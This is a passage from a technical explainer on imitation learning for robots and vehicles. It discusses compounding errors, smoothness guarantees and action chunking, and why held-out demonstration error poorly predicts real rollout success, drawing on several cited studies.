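The expert for A uses $a=-1.5$ and the expert for B uses $a=0.875$, so each removes the deviation in one step on its own machine. On the wrong machine, either reaction multiplies the deviation by 2.4 at every step. The best compromise is about $-0.31$, which still increases the deviation by 19 per cent per step on both machines, or about thirtyfold in 20 steps.

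With no commands, both machines would settle down on their own. Machine A does so only because its two coordinates influence each other, and copying the expert's demonstrated action cancels that influence. A simple policy can therefore copy the expert or keep both machines stable, but not both. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a machine built on this principle and found that sending random commands or none produced larger errors at first, but eventually did better than every learned policy in the same plot. The regression policy's rollout error rose during training even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell.

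### Why discrete actions are different

When actions come from a fixed set, such as the words in a sentence, a learner can match the expert exactly most of the time. Earlier proofs relied on this to show that the total error grows at most polynomially with the number of steps, and in some settings doesn't grow at all. With continuous actions, the learner almost never matches the expert exactly. It might turn at 179.9 degrees per second when the expert turns at 180.

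Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with functions of one variable whose slope is at most 1. From $n$ exact samples, a learner can reduce its typical error to about $1/n$. But in the worst case, its prediction still differs at least slightly from the true value with probability 1. The earlier proofs work only if that probability is small, so they don't apply here.

Dividing the actions into classes, as Pearce and Zhu did with mouse movements, makes exact matches possible again. But each class covers a range of actions, which introduces a rounding error, and the result of Simchowitz and colleagues implies that this error can also grow exponentially.

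### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is a worst-case result, so it proves that such problems exist but doesn't show how many real tasks resemble them. The proof depends on the learner not knowing how the machine responds. Engineers who do know can in principle consider only policies that keep the machine stable, although finding one may take a lot of computation.

Exponential growth in error also depends on the demonstrations being narrow. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the expert's states are spread out enough and the expert corrects disturbances, the error bound for ordinary behaviour cloning with smooth policies rises only in proportion to the number of steps. But if the machine is unstable without feedback and the demonstrations are narrow, they prove that no method can avoid exponential growth in the worst case, whatever kind of policy it produces.

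The vehicle at the wall doesn't exactly match either of these machines, because without steering, a heading error neither shrinks nor grows. The theorem also assumes a smooth expert, and the demonstrator's turn is abrupt. So the theorem doesn't predict the crash, but it does show that removing every sharp response from a task would not make imitation safe.

Sharp responses can even help limit deviations. For a simplified problem with one coordinate, where it is unknown whether pushing left or right corrects a deviation, Simchowitz and colleagues construct a policy that reverses its push from one band of deviation sizes to the next. If the push is wrong in one band, the deviation grows into a neighbouring band, where the push is right and removes it. The deviation never exceeds a fixed multiple of its starting size, whereas with any smooth deterministic policy it can grow exponentially. The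 bands get narrower towards zero, so the policy has to be extremely steep there.

### When the expert switches and the learner does not

In other theory, success depends on smoothness. *On the Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Smoothed Model Predictive Control* (Pfrommer, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2024) studies an expert that plans several steps ahead at each moment, within limits on the machine's position and commands. The expert's actions follow a different straight-line rule in each region of states, depending on which limits apply. Even a toy system with two coordinates has 261 regions.

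The analysis uses an earlier guarantee that the learner's path will stay close to the expert's throughout the run. The guarantee requires the expert to recover from small disturbances, and the learner to match both the expert's actions and how those actions change from state to state. Both policies must also be smooth, with limits on their steepness and on how quickly it changes.

Pfrommer and colleagues explain that, with smoothness, close agreement on the expert's path carries over to states near that path, so the learner also picks up the expert's ability to correct small errors. They warn, in a remark they don't prove, that the machine could become unstable if the expert moves from one rule to another and the learner doesn't copy the change. In the wall example, a policy misses such a change if it keeps driving straight after the expert has begun to turn.

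They address this problem by smoothing the expert before recording it, replacing each hard limit with a penalty that rises steeply as the machine approaches the limit. The smoothed expert departs from the original by an amount that grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{\eta}$, where $\eta$ is the strength of the penalty.

In the wall example, the equivalent is the gradual turn that starts at 1.4 m. Engineers can design an automatic controller to make this turn and check that it clears the wall before they record any demonstrations. But if a person demonstrated a sharp turn at 1.0 m, smoothing the recorded actions without also starting the turn earlier reduces the margin.

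### A fork in the path

Smoothness in this sense can't hold where some demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, because two vehicles that start almost together may end up far apart. Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023) point out in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* that this divergence is incompatible with the usual definitions of stability. Their learned policy is generative and chooses a path by outputting short sequences of low-level controllers. These controllers provide the stability by making the small corrections that keep the machine close to the chosen path.

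Their method also adds noise to the observed states during training and leaves the demonstrated actions unchanged. Near the fork, this mixes examples of both routes, so the probability of going left changes gradually with the vehicle's position, but each choice is still a full left or a full right. They add the same noise when the policy runs, which most engineers don't do, and prove that doing so is necessary in some situations.

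Under these conditions, the bound on the chance of straying from the demonstrated behaviour no longer grows exponentially. The bound still depends on how accurately the generative model learned the distribution of actions, and it holds only if the low-level controllers stabilise the machine. In a simulation of a four-rotor drone, a policy trained on one demonstration with such controllers and strong noise outperformed one trained on ten demonstrations with neither, though its results varied a lot between training runs.

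The same method could in principle preserve the turn at the wall. If the noise on the distance reading had a standard deviation of 0.05 m, the turn would usually begin within 0.1 m of the right place, and the spare 0.36 m easily covers that error. The turn would still have its full strength, because the noise affects when the policy turns and not how fast it turns.

### Action chunks limit errors but delay reactions

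A half-second action chunk can contain the whole turn at the wall. The vehicle then carries out the turn from a single prediction, which the policy cannot revise partway through.

Chunks can also stop errors from growing. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that if a machine is stable without feedback, long enough chunks keep the rollout error within a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, and that the constant doesn't depend on the length of the run. While a chunk is playing, the policy can't react wrongly to a deviation, and the machine's own stability reduces the deviation.

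Suppose a deviation shrinks by 10 per cent per step when the policy doesn't react, and a new decision can make it at most three times as large. After 11 steps the deviation has shrunk to less than a third, so even after the next decision it will be smaller than it was at the start. If a decision could make it nine times as large, 21 steps would be enough. The number of steps needed between decisions therefore grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which a decision can enlarge the deviation.

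The protection comes from carrying out the chunk, so a policy that predicts many actions but uses only the first before predicting again has no such guarantee. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Tool-Hang, the simulated insertion task, with policies that observed the full state and were trained on 100 demonstrations. Carrying out slightly more of each predicted chunk sharply raised the success rate, while the number of actions predicted mattered less.

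The guarantee usually covers a robot arm that receives target positions, because a fast low-level controller pulls the arm towards each target. It doesn't cover the vehicle, because nothing corrects the vehicle's heading while it executes a chunk of turn rates.

For machines that are unstable without feedback, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding small random disturbances during some of the expert's demonstrations and recording the actions the expert intended. The data then include examples of the expert recovering. The researchers also advise keeping some undisturbed demonstrations, because the disturbances shift the path away from the expert's normal one.

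The disadvantage of chunks is the delay. A wall visible from far away causes little trouble, because a chunk that begins at 1.2 m can include 0.1 s of straight driving followed by the turn. But if an obstacle appears just after a 0.5 s chunk has begun, the vehicle can't respond until the chunk ends, and by then it has moved 1.0 m. If the obstacle first appears 1.0 m ahead, at a random moment during the chunk, the response is delayed by more than 0.18 s in 64 per cent of cases, which is too late even for a full-strength turn.

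Joining chunks can also soften a response. Some systems average overlapping chunks to make the motion smoother. If one chunk goes left and the next goes right, averaging them brings back the compromise that generative policies were meant to avoid. Other systems blend from the last action of the old chunk into the new one, over 0.18 s in one recent system. If the vehicle's turn rate were blended this way, an abrupt turn would take 0.18 s to build up, which would use about half of the margin at the wall.

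### Longer memory and shorter chunks

That system comes from Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (August 2026). They report that leading robot policies carry out chunks for as long as 0.5 to 1 second before observing again. They argue that this helps because people act on what they remember, while most policies receive only the last one or two frames. A long chunk makes up for the missing memory by reducing how often the policy has to guess what the demonstrator was doing.

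The researchers trained diffusion policies on four simulated tasks. Each policy received two frames and predicted 15 actions, and the researchers varied how many of the 15 it carried out. With human demonstrations, success was highest at an intermediate number. When the demonstrations came from automatic experts whose actions depended only on what the policy could observe, carrying out one action at a time worked best on every task, and success fell almost steadily as the number rose.

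On a furniture-assembly task, the automatic expert was also given some habits that depend on the past, such as waiting for a hidden number of steps or repeating an alignment movement up to three times. With these habits, chunks of intermediate length became best again.

The failures at short chunk lengths fit this explanation. One robot repeatedly lined itself up with a table leg but never grasped it. Another jittered until time ran out, alternating between two ways of pushing a block. Pauses are a particular problem because a policy with only two frames of input has no record of how long it has been waiting. If a demonstrator waits ten steps before moving, the policy may wait far too long.

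The jitter also shows that a policy with less memory than its demonstrator can move jerkily even if each plan is smooth. The demonstrator remembers which side of the block to push, but the policy chooses again at every step, so successive choices can contradict each other. At a quick turn, the same fault could make the policy start and stop repeatedly.

Zeng and colleagues compared this explanation with the growth of errors that Zhang and colleagues emphasise. On the furniture task with only 100 demonstrations, even the policy trained on the memoryless expert did best with chunks of four actions, which suggests that errors were growing. With 200 or more demonstrations, that advantage largely disappeared. Recording expert corrections to the policy's own failures changed the best chunk length very little. Zhang and colleagues used 50 or 100 demonstrations for their Tool-Hang results, so the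 amount of data may explain part of the disagreement, though Zeng and colleagues made their detailed comparison on only one task.

Giving the policy more frames reduced its need for long chunks. On the furniture task with 200 human demonstrations, policies with 2 frames did best carrying out six actions at a time, while those with 16 or 20 frames did best with one or two. With 1,000 demonstrations from the automatic expert with hidden habits, the best long-memory policy succeeded in 93.2 per cent of attempts, carrying out fewer than four actions at a time. The best two-frame policy succeeded in 90.6 per cent, carrying out six.

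They also tested two tasks on real robots that choose ten actions a second. Each figure comes from 20 attempts.

| Task | 2 frames, 0.2 s chunks | 2 frames, 0.8 s chunks | 8 frames, 0.2 s chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip a single pill out of a bottle | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Slide a paper slip into a small bag | 60% | 80% | 85% |

With so few attempts, the advantage of the long-memory policies over the short-memory ones with long chunks could be chance. But the long-memory policies were at least similarly successful while observing four times as often, so at 2 m/s the vehicle would travel 0.4 m between observations instead of 1.6 m.

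Even 0.2 s is slightly longer than the 0.18 s margin at the wall, so an obstacle that appears at the worst moment would still cause a crash. Increasing the memory to 12 frames also reduced success with the short chunks to 75 per cent on both tasks, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to long histories requiring more data.

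## Why held-out error can miss a lost turn

Suppose a demonstrated turn has size 1 and fills 1 per cent of the recorded frames. In all the other frames the demonstrator drives straight, at a turn rate of 0. One policy matches the demonstrator exactly except that it never turns. Another makes the turn but is off by 0.12 in every frame. Their mean squared errors on held-out demonstrations are

$$0.01\times 1^2=0.010 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.12^2=0.0144.$$

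The policy that never turns gets the better score. If a turn fills a share $\rho$ of the frames, leaving it out adds no more to the held-out error than an error of $\sqrt{\rho}$ in every frame would. That per-frame error is 0.1 for a turn that fills 1 per cent of the frames and about 0.03 for one that fills 0.1 per cent.

In the wall example, a size of 1 means 180 degrees per second, so an error of 0.12 is about 22 degrees per second. The half-second turn fills 1 per cent of a 50-second run. If the error's sign alternates from frame to frame, at 20 frames a second, the vehicle's heading wobbles by about one degree. That vehicle still makes the turn, while the one with the better score hits the wall every time.

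Held-out error can miss a lost turn because it averages the few frames that matter with many others. It is also measured only in states that the demonstrator reached, and errors of equal size can have very different consequences.

### Back on the demonstrator's path at every frame

One policy steers by the heading alone. It drives straight while the heading is zero, and once the heading has begun to change, it turns at the full rate until the heading reaches 90 degrees. The recorded turn has ten frames, 9 degrees apart, and the policy is wrong only in the first, when the vehicle still points at the wall. One wrong frame in 1,000 gives a mean squared error of 0.001, less than a tenth of the error of the policy that turns successfully.

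In a rollout, the vehicle starts with a heading of zero, and the policy keeps the heading at zero. The vehicle never reaches the states in the nine frames that the policy would have handled correctly, and it drives into the wall. The held-out test doesn't detect this failure because at each new frame the policy receives the demonstrator's observation, including a heading that the demonstrator had already changed.

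*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of driving research, concludes that tests on fixed recordings can't measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover from them. Such tests therefore miss the growth of errors described in the previous section.

### Equal errors with unequal consequences

A policy that turns at half the demonstrated rate hits the wall. Its error is 0.5 during the turn, which gives a mean squared error of 0.0025. A policy that turns at one and a half times the demonstrated rate has the same error, but if it straightens up at 90 degrees, it clears the wall by 0.58 m, more than the demonstrator did.

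The order of the errors matters too. An error of 22 degrees per second that alternates in sign does little harm. If the error is always to the left, the mean squared error is still 0.0144, but on the straight approach the vehicle drives in a circle with a radius of about 5.3 m.

Held-out error can also penalise a good action, such as passing the pillar on the side the held-out demonstrator didn't take. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists penalties for valid alternatives as one structural reason why tests on recordings disagree with tests in which the policy drives.

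### Two driving models with similar errors

In an early systematic comparison, *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks to steer a simulated car from camera images. They measured each network's steering error on recorded drives, then had it attempt 25 trips through a town with traffic.

Two of the networks predicted the recorded steering about equally well. The first, trained on squared error with a single forward-facing camera, could drive straight for a while but crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. The second, trained on absolute error with three cameras, completed most of its trips. A plot of the steering over time shows the first network making a large but brief error in a turn. Codevilla and colleagues note that such an error can cause a crash but is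 hard to detect in an average.

They also correlated error with success across the networks, in a town and weather that the training data did not include. For squared error, the correlation had a strength of 0.39, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. They had first discarded the half of the networks with the largest errors. Discarding these networks tends to weaken the correlation, but it resembles the choice engineers face, because they can usually reject a very bad model without help.

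Changing the recordings helped more than changing the formula. The correlation rose to 0.54 when the recordings included drives with disturbed steering, and to 0.77 when they included images from two side cameras facing 30 degrees left and right. A side camera shows roughly what the car would see if it pointed the wrong way, so the test covers some states that the demonstrator avoided.

With the original recordings, absolute error reached 0.61, and sorting the steering into left, straight and right and counting the wrong answers reached 0.65. This count ranks the policies in the opening example correctly. With a threshold of 0.2 between driving straight and turning, the noisy policy makes no mistakes, and the one that never turns is wrong in 1 per cent of frames. Absolute error favours the policy that never turns even more than squared error does, giving it 0.010 against 0.12 for the noisy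 policy, so its advantage over squared error probably didn't come from detecting missed turns.

Codevilla and colleagues expected a steady bias to matter more than random errors, but adding up the errors over successive frames did not improve the correlation. Nor did giving more weight to errors at high speed.

They then tested whether the scores could identify the best driver among networks that differed in only one design choice. The network with the lowest squared error was the best driver in 6 of 12 comparisons. Counting the frames in which the error exceeded a tenth of the demonstrated steering angle identified the best driver in 10 of the 12.

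One design choice was to balance the training data so that large steering angles appeared as often as small ones. In the new town, balancing raised the share of completed trips from 36 to 56 per cent, while the mean squared error barely changed, from 0.0065 to 0.0066. The gain is only five trips out of 25, but we would expect this pattern if balancing improved the turns and the average error hid the improvement.

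Real recordings show the same effect of averaging. Codevilla and colleagues broke down the accuracy of three existing models, which choose between accelerating, braking, left and right, on 1,816 dashboard-camera videos. All three were right in about 90 per cent of the frames of straight driving, but in only 32, 49 and 51 per cent of the frames in turns. Their overall accuracy was 78, 82 and 83 per cent, which hides most of the difference between the worst and best models in turns. Nobody let these models drive, so how that difference would affect a journey is unknown.

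### Success that rises along with the loss

Engineers also use held-out demonstrations to choose a checkpoint, a copy of the network saved during training. In most supervised learning, they keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, meaning the loss used in training, measured on held-out data. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, tested this rule on simulated robot arms by running every checkpoint 50 times.

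The validation loss was usually lowest early, after 100 to 300 passes of training, while the best success rate came much later. In many runs, the loss and the success rate rose together. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss, or the last one, gave a success rate 10 to 100 per cent below the best.

More held-out data did not solve the problem. With 30 per cent of the demonstrations held out, the best checkpoint placed a square nut on a rod in 80.7 per cent of attempts, while the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss succeeded in 2.7 per cent. On Transport, where two arms pass a hammer between them, the figures were 64.0 and 0.7 per cent. Mandlekar and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by its success rate in rollouts, which inflates that rate slightly, but luck can't explain gaps this large.

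The form of the loss may explain part of the rise. These policies output a mixture of bell curves, and the loss depends on how much probability the mixture gives to the demonstrated action. An overconfident network makes its curves too narrow, so even a small miss raises the loss a lot. But when the robot acts, Mandlekar and colleagues replace the learned widths with a tiny fixed one. The loss can therefore get worse because of widths that don't affect the robot's behaviour.

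Losses for diffusion and flow policies have a similar weakness. They measure how well the network repairs a demonstration at every level of deliberate corruption, not how good the final action is. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, measured held-out loss and action error at ten points during training. For a diffusion policy and a flow policy, the held-out loss was lowest at the first point and then rose to between 2 and 5.3 times that value. Meanwhile, the action error stayed level with few demonstrations and fell by up to 29 per cent with many.

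Cowling attributes this to memorisation. Long training pulls a corrupted action towards one from the training data, as the lookup-table result from He and colleagues suggests. On a held-out frame, that makes many of the separate repairs wrong, but the complete refinement ends at an action that suits the situation better as training continues. Stopping each run at its lowest loss would have ended it after a tenth of its training, when the action error was up to 41 per cent higher than at the end.

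An independent study of a chess task found the same pattern in the loss. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, trained a flow policy to move a king between two named squares and ran each model 1,000 times in simulation. With 100 demonstrations, the validation loss was lowest after about 2,000 updates, but the policy at that point never succeeded. By the end of training, the loss had more than doubled, but the policy succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts.

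Action error did not distinguish their better models from their worse ones either. After about 79,000 updates, it was between 22 and 24 mm for all five dataset sizes, while success ranged from 8 to 48 per cent. A grasp that is a few millimetres off topples the king, so a model that succeeds nearly half the time can't be making 22 mm errors at the grasp. Much of the error probably comes from the scripted demonstrator's random variation in speed and path, which no policy can predict.

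Kripner and Straka trained each model only once. They measured error before the final stage of training but success rate after it, and in one case that stage raised the success rate from 29 to 60 per cent. The finished models' errors might differ from each other more than the measured errors do.

### Arms that never moved

Cowling's main experiment compared held-out error with success on a real robot. A low-cost arm had to pick up a green ball that lay among two red ones and drop it into a basket within 30 seconds. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations:

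- ACT, which uses a hidden code and minimises absolute error
- Diffusion Policy, a diffusion policy trained from scratch
- SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$, two flow policies that start from networks already trained on other robots' data

The study scored 82 checkpoints on 25 held-out demonstrations and compared the scores with results from 930 rollouts. The main score was action error, the average absolute difference between the predicted and demonstrated joint positions over the steps the robot would carry out before predicting again.

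For the policies trained on 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between action error and success was +0.90, meaning that policies with lower errors tended to do worse. If the error were a useful score, the correlation would be close to -1. The ranking has only five entries, with two versions of Diffusion Policy counted separately, and a random order would produce a correlation this high about 4 per cent of the time. Part of the inversion also comes from differences in prediction length. Errors grow as a prediction reaches further ahead, and the score covers 100 steps for ACT but only 24 for Diffusion Policy.

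Diffusion Policy trained on the original demonstrations had the lowest held-out error in the study, but it succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts across all dataset sizes. The companion study, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026), reports that the arm never left its rest pose in 106 of those rollouts. The policy succeeded in three of the other four.

In each demonstration, the arm sat idle, typically for 2.8 seconds, before the operator moved it. The correct action in those frames is to hold still, so a policy that never starts scores well on them. The held-out recordings never show an arm that has waited too long, because the operator always moved it eventually. The heading-only policy at the wall fails similarly, because it never makes the first move.

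Cowling slightly overstates the case in arguing that no held-out frame penalises a policy for failing to start. Predictions made in the 24 frames (0.8 seconds) before the first movement extend into that movement, so they should show some error. But those frames make up less than 5 per cent of an average demonstration.

Removing the idle stretch from the training data raised success from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70 in a comparison of models matched for dataset size and random seed. The held-out error got slightly worse. The errors with and without the idle stretch were measured on different sets of frames, so they aren't directly comparable, but the improvement could not be predicted from either.

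The idle frames are probably not the whole cause. With 84 idle frames and 24 steps carried out per prediction, more than a quarter of the demonstrated sequences that begin at rest include the first movement. A policy that sampled faithfully from those sequences would almost certainly start moving within 30 seconds, because it would make dozens of predictions in that time.

Lighting seems to have contributed. Cowling ran the tests in dimmer light than the recordings. In brighter light, the same kind of policy started in 16 of 50 rollouts instead of 2 of 50. Chance in training may also matter. Two models that Cowling retrained on the original demonstrations, with a running average of the network's weights, started in 12 of 20 rollouts, compared with 2 of 20 for their counterparts. The held-out errors of such pairs differed by at most 1.5 per cent.

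SmolVLA also often failed to start, in 94 of 200 rollouts. Four SmolVLA models were trained on the same 200 demonstrations and differed only in the randomness of training. In ten rollouts each, they started 2, 3, 6 and 10 times, although their held-out errors differed by about 1 per cent.

The study has one author and covers one task on one arm. The operator who judged the rollouts knew which model was running, though a later check against the recordings changed only 27 of 1,340 judgements in the wider set. Most checkpoints had only ten rollouts, so their success rates are uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. Cowling tested only the final checkpoint of each training run on the robot, so the results don't show whether success changes with action error during training.

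### What held-out error does track

Action error did reflect how much the policies learned from more data. As the number of demonstrations rose from 12 to 200, it fell by 31 to 40 per cent for every policy, and success generally rose. Cowling considers action error a sound guide to when training can stop and a good way to spot a broken training run.

But the number of demonstrations predicted success just as well as held-out error did. Among models trained on the same number of demonstrations, Cowling found no reliable relation between error and success. If an engineer already knew how much data each model was trained on, the error would have helped little in choosing which one to put on the robot.

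SmolVLA's action error was more informative once the arm had moved. The rank correlation between error and how often the arm started was only -0.18, but among the rollouts that started, the correlation between error and success was -0.81. Success in those rollouts also rose from 11 to 71 per cent as the number of demonstrations increased, which may largely explain the -0.81 correlation.

Comparing two policies gives some further support. SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ both carry out 50 steps per prediction, so their errors are comparable. With 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA's error was 4.98 and $\pi_{0.5}$'s was 5.11. In rollouts where the arm moved, SmolVLA succeeded 71 per cent of the time and $\pi_{0.5}$ 73 per cent. Over all rollouts, SmolVLA's success rate fell to 38 per cent, while $\pi_{0.5}$'s was still 73 per cent. The error was a fair guide to how well each policy did the part of the task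 that the recordings cover, but it did not reflect SmolVLA's failures to start.

Other robot studies reach different conclusions about how far to trust held-out error, partly because they compare different things. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, compared 27 checkpoints on simulated tasks and found a rank correlation of -0.61 between ordinary held-out error and success. When only the length of training varied, the correlation was -1.00. When only the amount of data varied, it was +0.90, so policies with higher error tended to succeed more often, whereas Cowling found that the error fell as expected in the same kind of comparison. Huang and colleagues summarise each policy by its median squared error across frames, which hardly changes when a policy misses a turn that fills 1 per cent of the frames.

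On real robots, *The Great March 100* (2026) found a clear relation between larger prediction errors and less success. It compared only three models, and one, a diffusion policy, did badly on most tasks, so the result shows that error can identify a weak model but not that it can rank good ones. In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) built a system that automatically tests robot policies on real arms. Its results matched tests run by people more reliably than validation error did.

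Results from driving research are also mixed. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five driving models on recordings and in simulation. The model with the largest error on the recordings also drove worst in simulation, but the one with the smallest error did not drive best.

Scores based on the consequences of a planned path predict driving quality better than the path's average distance from the recorded one. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that earlier work found no reliable correlation between that distance and driving quality. A score that combines collisions, staying on the road and progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with driving quality. That figure comes from published results for only eight methods, and some of them still ranked differently when they had to drive.

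## Faithful, successful and natural behaviour compared

A rollout shows whether the vehicle clears the wall, but held-out error does not. A vehicle that clears the wall may still drive very differently from its demonstrators, and people watching may see at once that no human is driving. Success, faithfulness and naturalness are separate properties, and a change that improves one can damage another.

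### What each property measures

Success depends only on whether a rollout meets a chosen criterion for the task, such as ending up parallel to the wall without touching it. The success rate is the share of rollouts that meet this criterion.

Faithfulness compares the policy with its demonstrators. Let $\tau$ be a whole run, from the first frame to the last. A policy is perfectly faithful if, from the same starting conditions,

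$$p_{\text{policy}}(\tau)=p_{\text{demonstrators}}(\tau),$$

so that every kind of run is as common in the rollouts as in the demonstrations. Nobody can check this for all possible runs. In practice, engineers compare a few features, such as when the turn starts, how fast it gets and how far it goes, and can only call the policy faithful in those features.

Naturalness depends on observers. In one common test, they watch a video of a person beside a video of the policy and are asked which one shows the person. If they are right only half the time, they can't tell the two apart. The result can change with the observers, the length of the videos and the wording of the question.

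A policy that was perfectly faithful to skilled people would succeed as often as they do, and observers could not tell it from them. In practice, a policy can have some of the three properties (faithfulness, success and naturalness) without the others, because real policies are only approximately faithful and because some demonstrators are machines or make mistakes.

### One property without the others

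Suppose the demonstrator is an automatic controller that turns too slowly and hits the wall in exactly the same way every time. A policy that copies it perfectly is faithful but unsuccessful, and few observers would mistake its identical crashes for human driving. A second policy that twitches left and right all the way to the wall but still clears it is successful, but neither faithful nor natural. A third policy might drift into the wall, brush it and correct itself. Observers may take this for a distracted person's driving, but it is unsuccessful because contact counts as failure, and unfaithful because the controller never recovered after hitting the wall.

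A policy can also be nearly faithful and still fail. For example, a vehicle can hit the wall because it starts a turn 0.2 s late, even if it turns at the demonstrated rate and its motion looks almost the same as the demonstration until then.

A less faithful policy is sometimes better. If a player's hand trembles, the view might wobble by 0.2 degrees either way ten times a second. A policy that aims the same way without the wobble is less faithful, but it should hit at least as many targets, and most engineers would prefer it.

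The loss matters more when a policy replaces a late, fast turn with an early, gentle one. A vehicle that starts turning 2.0 m from the wall at a constant 70 degrees per second ends up 0.36 m from it, as the demonstrator did. But it starts half a second before any demonstrator would, turns at 39 per cent of the demonstrators' rate and takes 1.3 s instead of 0.5 s. A passenger may prefer this, but a game designer who wanted an opponent with human reactions would not.

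The definition refers to whole runs because a policy can match the demonstrators in every frame and still move differently. For example, the policy that draws each frame of the flick independently makes the view twitch, but a frame-by-frame comparison doesn't reveal this.

### Reasons to smooth

One reason to smooth a policy's actions is to avoid copying the jerks, pauses and jitter in human demonstrations, as *Frequency-Guided Action Diffusion via Sub-Frequency Manifold Traversal* aims to do. In *Smooth Imitation Learning via Smooth Costs and Smooth Policies*, Chaudhary (2021) adds safety, lower energy use, predictable behaviour and, in camera work, appearance. Chaudhary's method penalises sharp changes of action between neighbouring states. On simulated control tasks, its policies were smoother and scored higher than those of a leading imitation method of the time.

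In some tasks, smooth output is a goal in itself. Le, Kang and colleagues (2016), in *Smooth Imitation Learning for Online Sequence Prediction*, trained a policy to point a broadcast camera at a sports match. The policy received noisy estimates of the players' positions and learned from the camera angles a professional operator chose. Viewers prefer fluid movement that keeps the play adequately in frame to jittery movement that constantly adjusts for perfect framing.

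Their policy combines two predictions. A set of decision trees, $f$, proposes an angle from the players' positions $x_t$ and the camera's recent angles. A simple function, $h$, predicts the angle from the recent angles alone. The camera moves to a weighted average, which in the simplest version is

$$a_t=\frac{f(x_t,a_{t-1})+\lambda\,h(a_{t-1})}{1+\lambda}.$$

If $h$ returns the previous angle, a large $\lambda$ tends to keep the camera still. In the experiments, $h$ was a weighted sum of several recent angles. Such a sum can continue a steady pan, so a large $\lambda$ then suppresses changes of speed more than movement.

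The policy's input includes its own past camera angles, so errors can compound. Le and colleagues therefore trained in rounds, running the current policy, correcting it and retraining. They didn't need the operator for this, because the camera doesn't affect the players and the operator's recorded angle therefore remains a sensible target wherever the policy has pointed the camera.

Aiming for that target at once can make the policy jerky. Let $\Omega$ be the average gap between the operator's angle and the policy's previous one, and $\omega$ the average error of trees that ignore past angles. Le and colleagues prove that if they train the simplest version directly on the operator's angles, the new policy's angle changes on average by at least

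$$\frac{\Omega-3\omega}{1+\lambda}$$

per frame. With $\lambda=9$, an error of 1 degree and a gap of 13 degrees, that is a full degree per frame. In early rounds, they used targets between the policy's angle and the operator's, then moved the targets towards the operator's as the policy improved.

They measured smoothness by the average change in angle between successive frames, and accuracy by the mean squared distance from the operator's angles. Targets closer to the policy's own angle were smoother but less accurate. After fewer than ten rounds, the plotted camera angles followed the operator's closely, without the jitter that appeared when they left out $h$.

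*Smooth Imitation Learning*, a shorter account of the same project by Le, Yue and Carr, gives an example in which smoothing makes a policy match the operator's camera angle less closely but the operator's speed more closely. Suppose the camera points 10 degrees away from a stationary target. It could turn back in 0.1 s at 100 degrees per second, or in 1 s at 10 degrees per second. Added up over time, the squared error in angle is ten times as large for the slow correction, but the squared error in speed is only a tenth as large.

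Smoothing is compatible with faithfulness here because professional operators already pan smoothly. This is less certain where demonstrators make quick movements on purpose.

### Holding back fast variation in a diffusion policy

The frequency-guided method of 2026 applies the same idea to action chunks. During training, it splits each demonstrated chunk into slow and fast waves, removes those above a randomly chosen cut-off frequency and gives the network that cut-off as an input. When the policy acts, it starts refining with only the slow waves and raises the cut-off at each step until all the waves are included. Each step also blends in a prediction made for the lowest cut-off, with a weight that shrinks to zero. The policy therefore settles the broad movement early and can add fast variation only late in the process.

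Adding this to an existing diffusion policy raised average success from 52.9 to 56.6 per cent on six simulated gripper tasks, and from 55.9 to 60.3 per cent on seven tasks with robot hands. One of the gripper tasks showed no gain. The evidence about smoothness comes from the first 32 steps of one task, in which the arm reaches for a can. The average jerk, a measure of how abruptly the acceleration changes, fell by 20 per cent. The average change between successive commands fell by only 0.5 per cent, so the arm moved about as much as before but less abruptly.

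Reaching for a stationary can requires no quick response, so these measurements can't show whether the learner would preserve one. The paper also lists occasional over-smoothing as a limitation and says it harms tasks that need fine, precise movements.

### Why frequency does not separate a tremor from a turn

Both methods can soften quick turns, and so can stopping training early. For example, suppose that in the simplest version of the camera rule, $\lambda$ is 9, the policy runs at 60 frames a second, and $f$ always gives the demonstrated angle exactly. The view then closes only a tenth of the gap to that angle in each frame.

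The rule reduces a tremor of ten cycles per second to about a tenth of its size, as intended, but it also cuts the peak speed of the 90-degree flick to 47 per cent. By the time the demonstrator has finished the flick, the view has turned only 27 degrees, and it needs another 0.3 s to cover 90 per cent of the distance. A needless side-to-side correction that repeats once a second keeps 71 per cent of its size. The rule weakens this correction less than the useful flick because the correction is slower.

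No choice of $\lambda$ corrects this order, because the flick lasts 0.1 s, exactly as long as one cycle of the tremor, and contains frequencies both below and above the tremor's. Speed is a better way to tell them apart, since the tremor never moves the view faster than about 13 degrees per second and the flick reaches 900. The observation also helps, because the tremor continues whatever is on the screen, while the flick follows a cue.

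The diffusion method has some access to that second clue. Its network receives the observation, and its last refinement steps include every wave, so it can in principle restore a fast movement that the demonstrations consistently contain. But its schedule holds back fast waves in the same way at every observation, even when a cue has just appeared.

### What observers take for human movement

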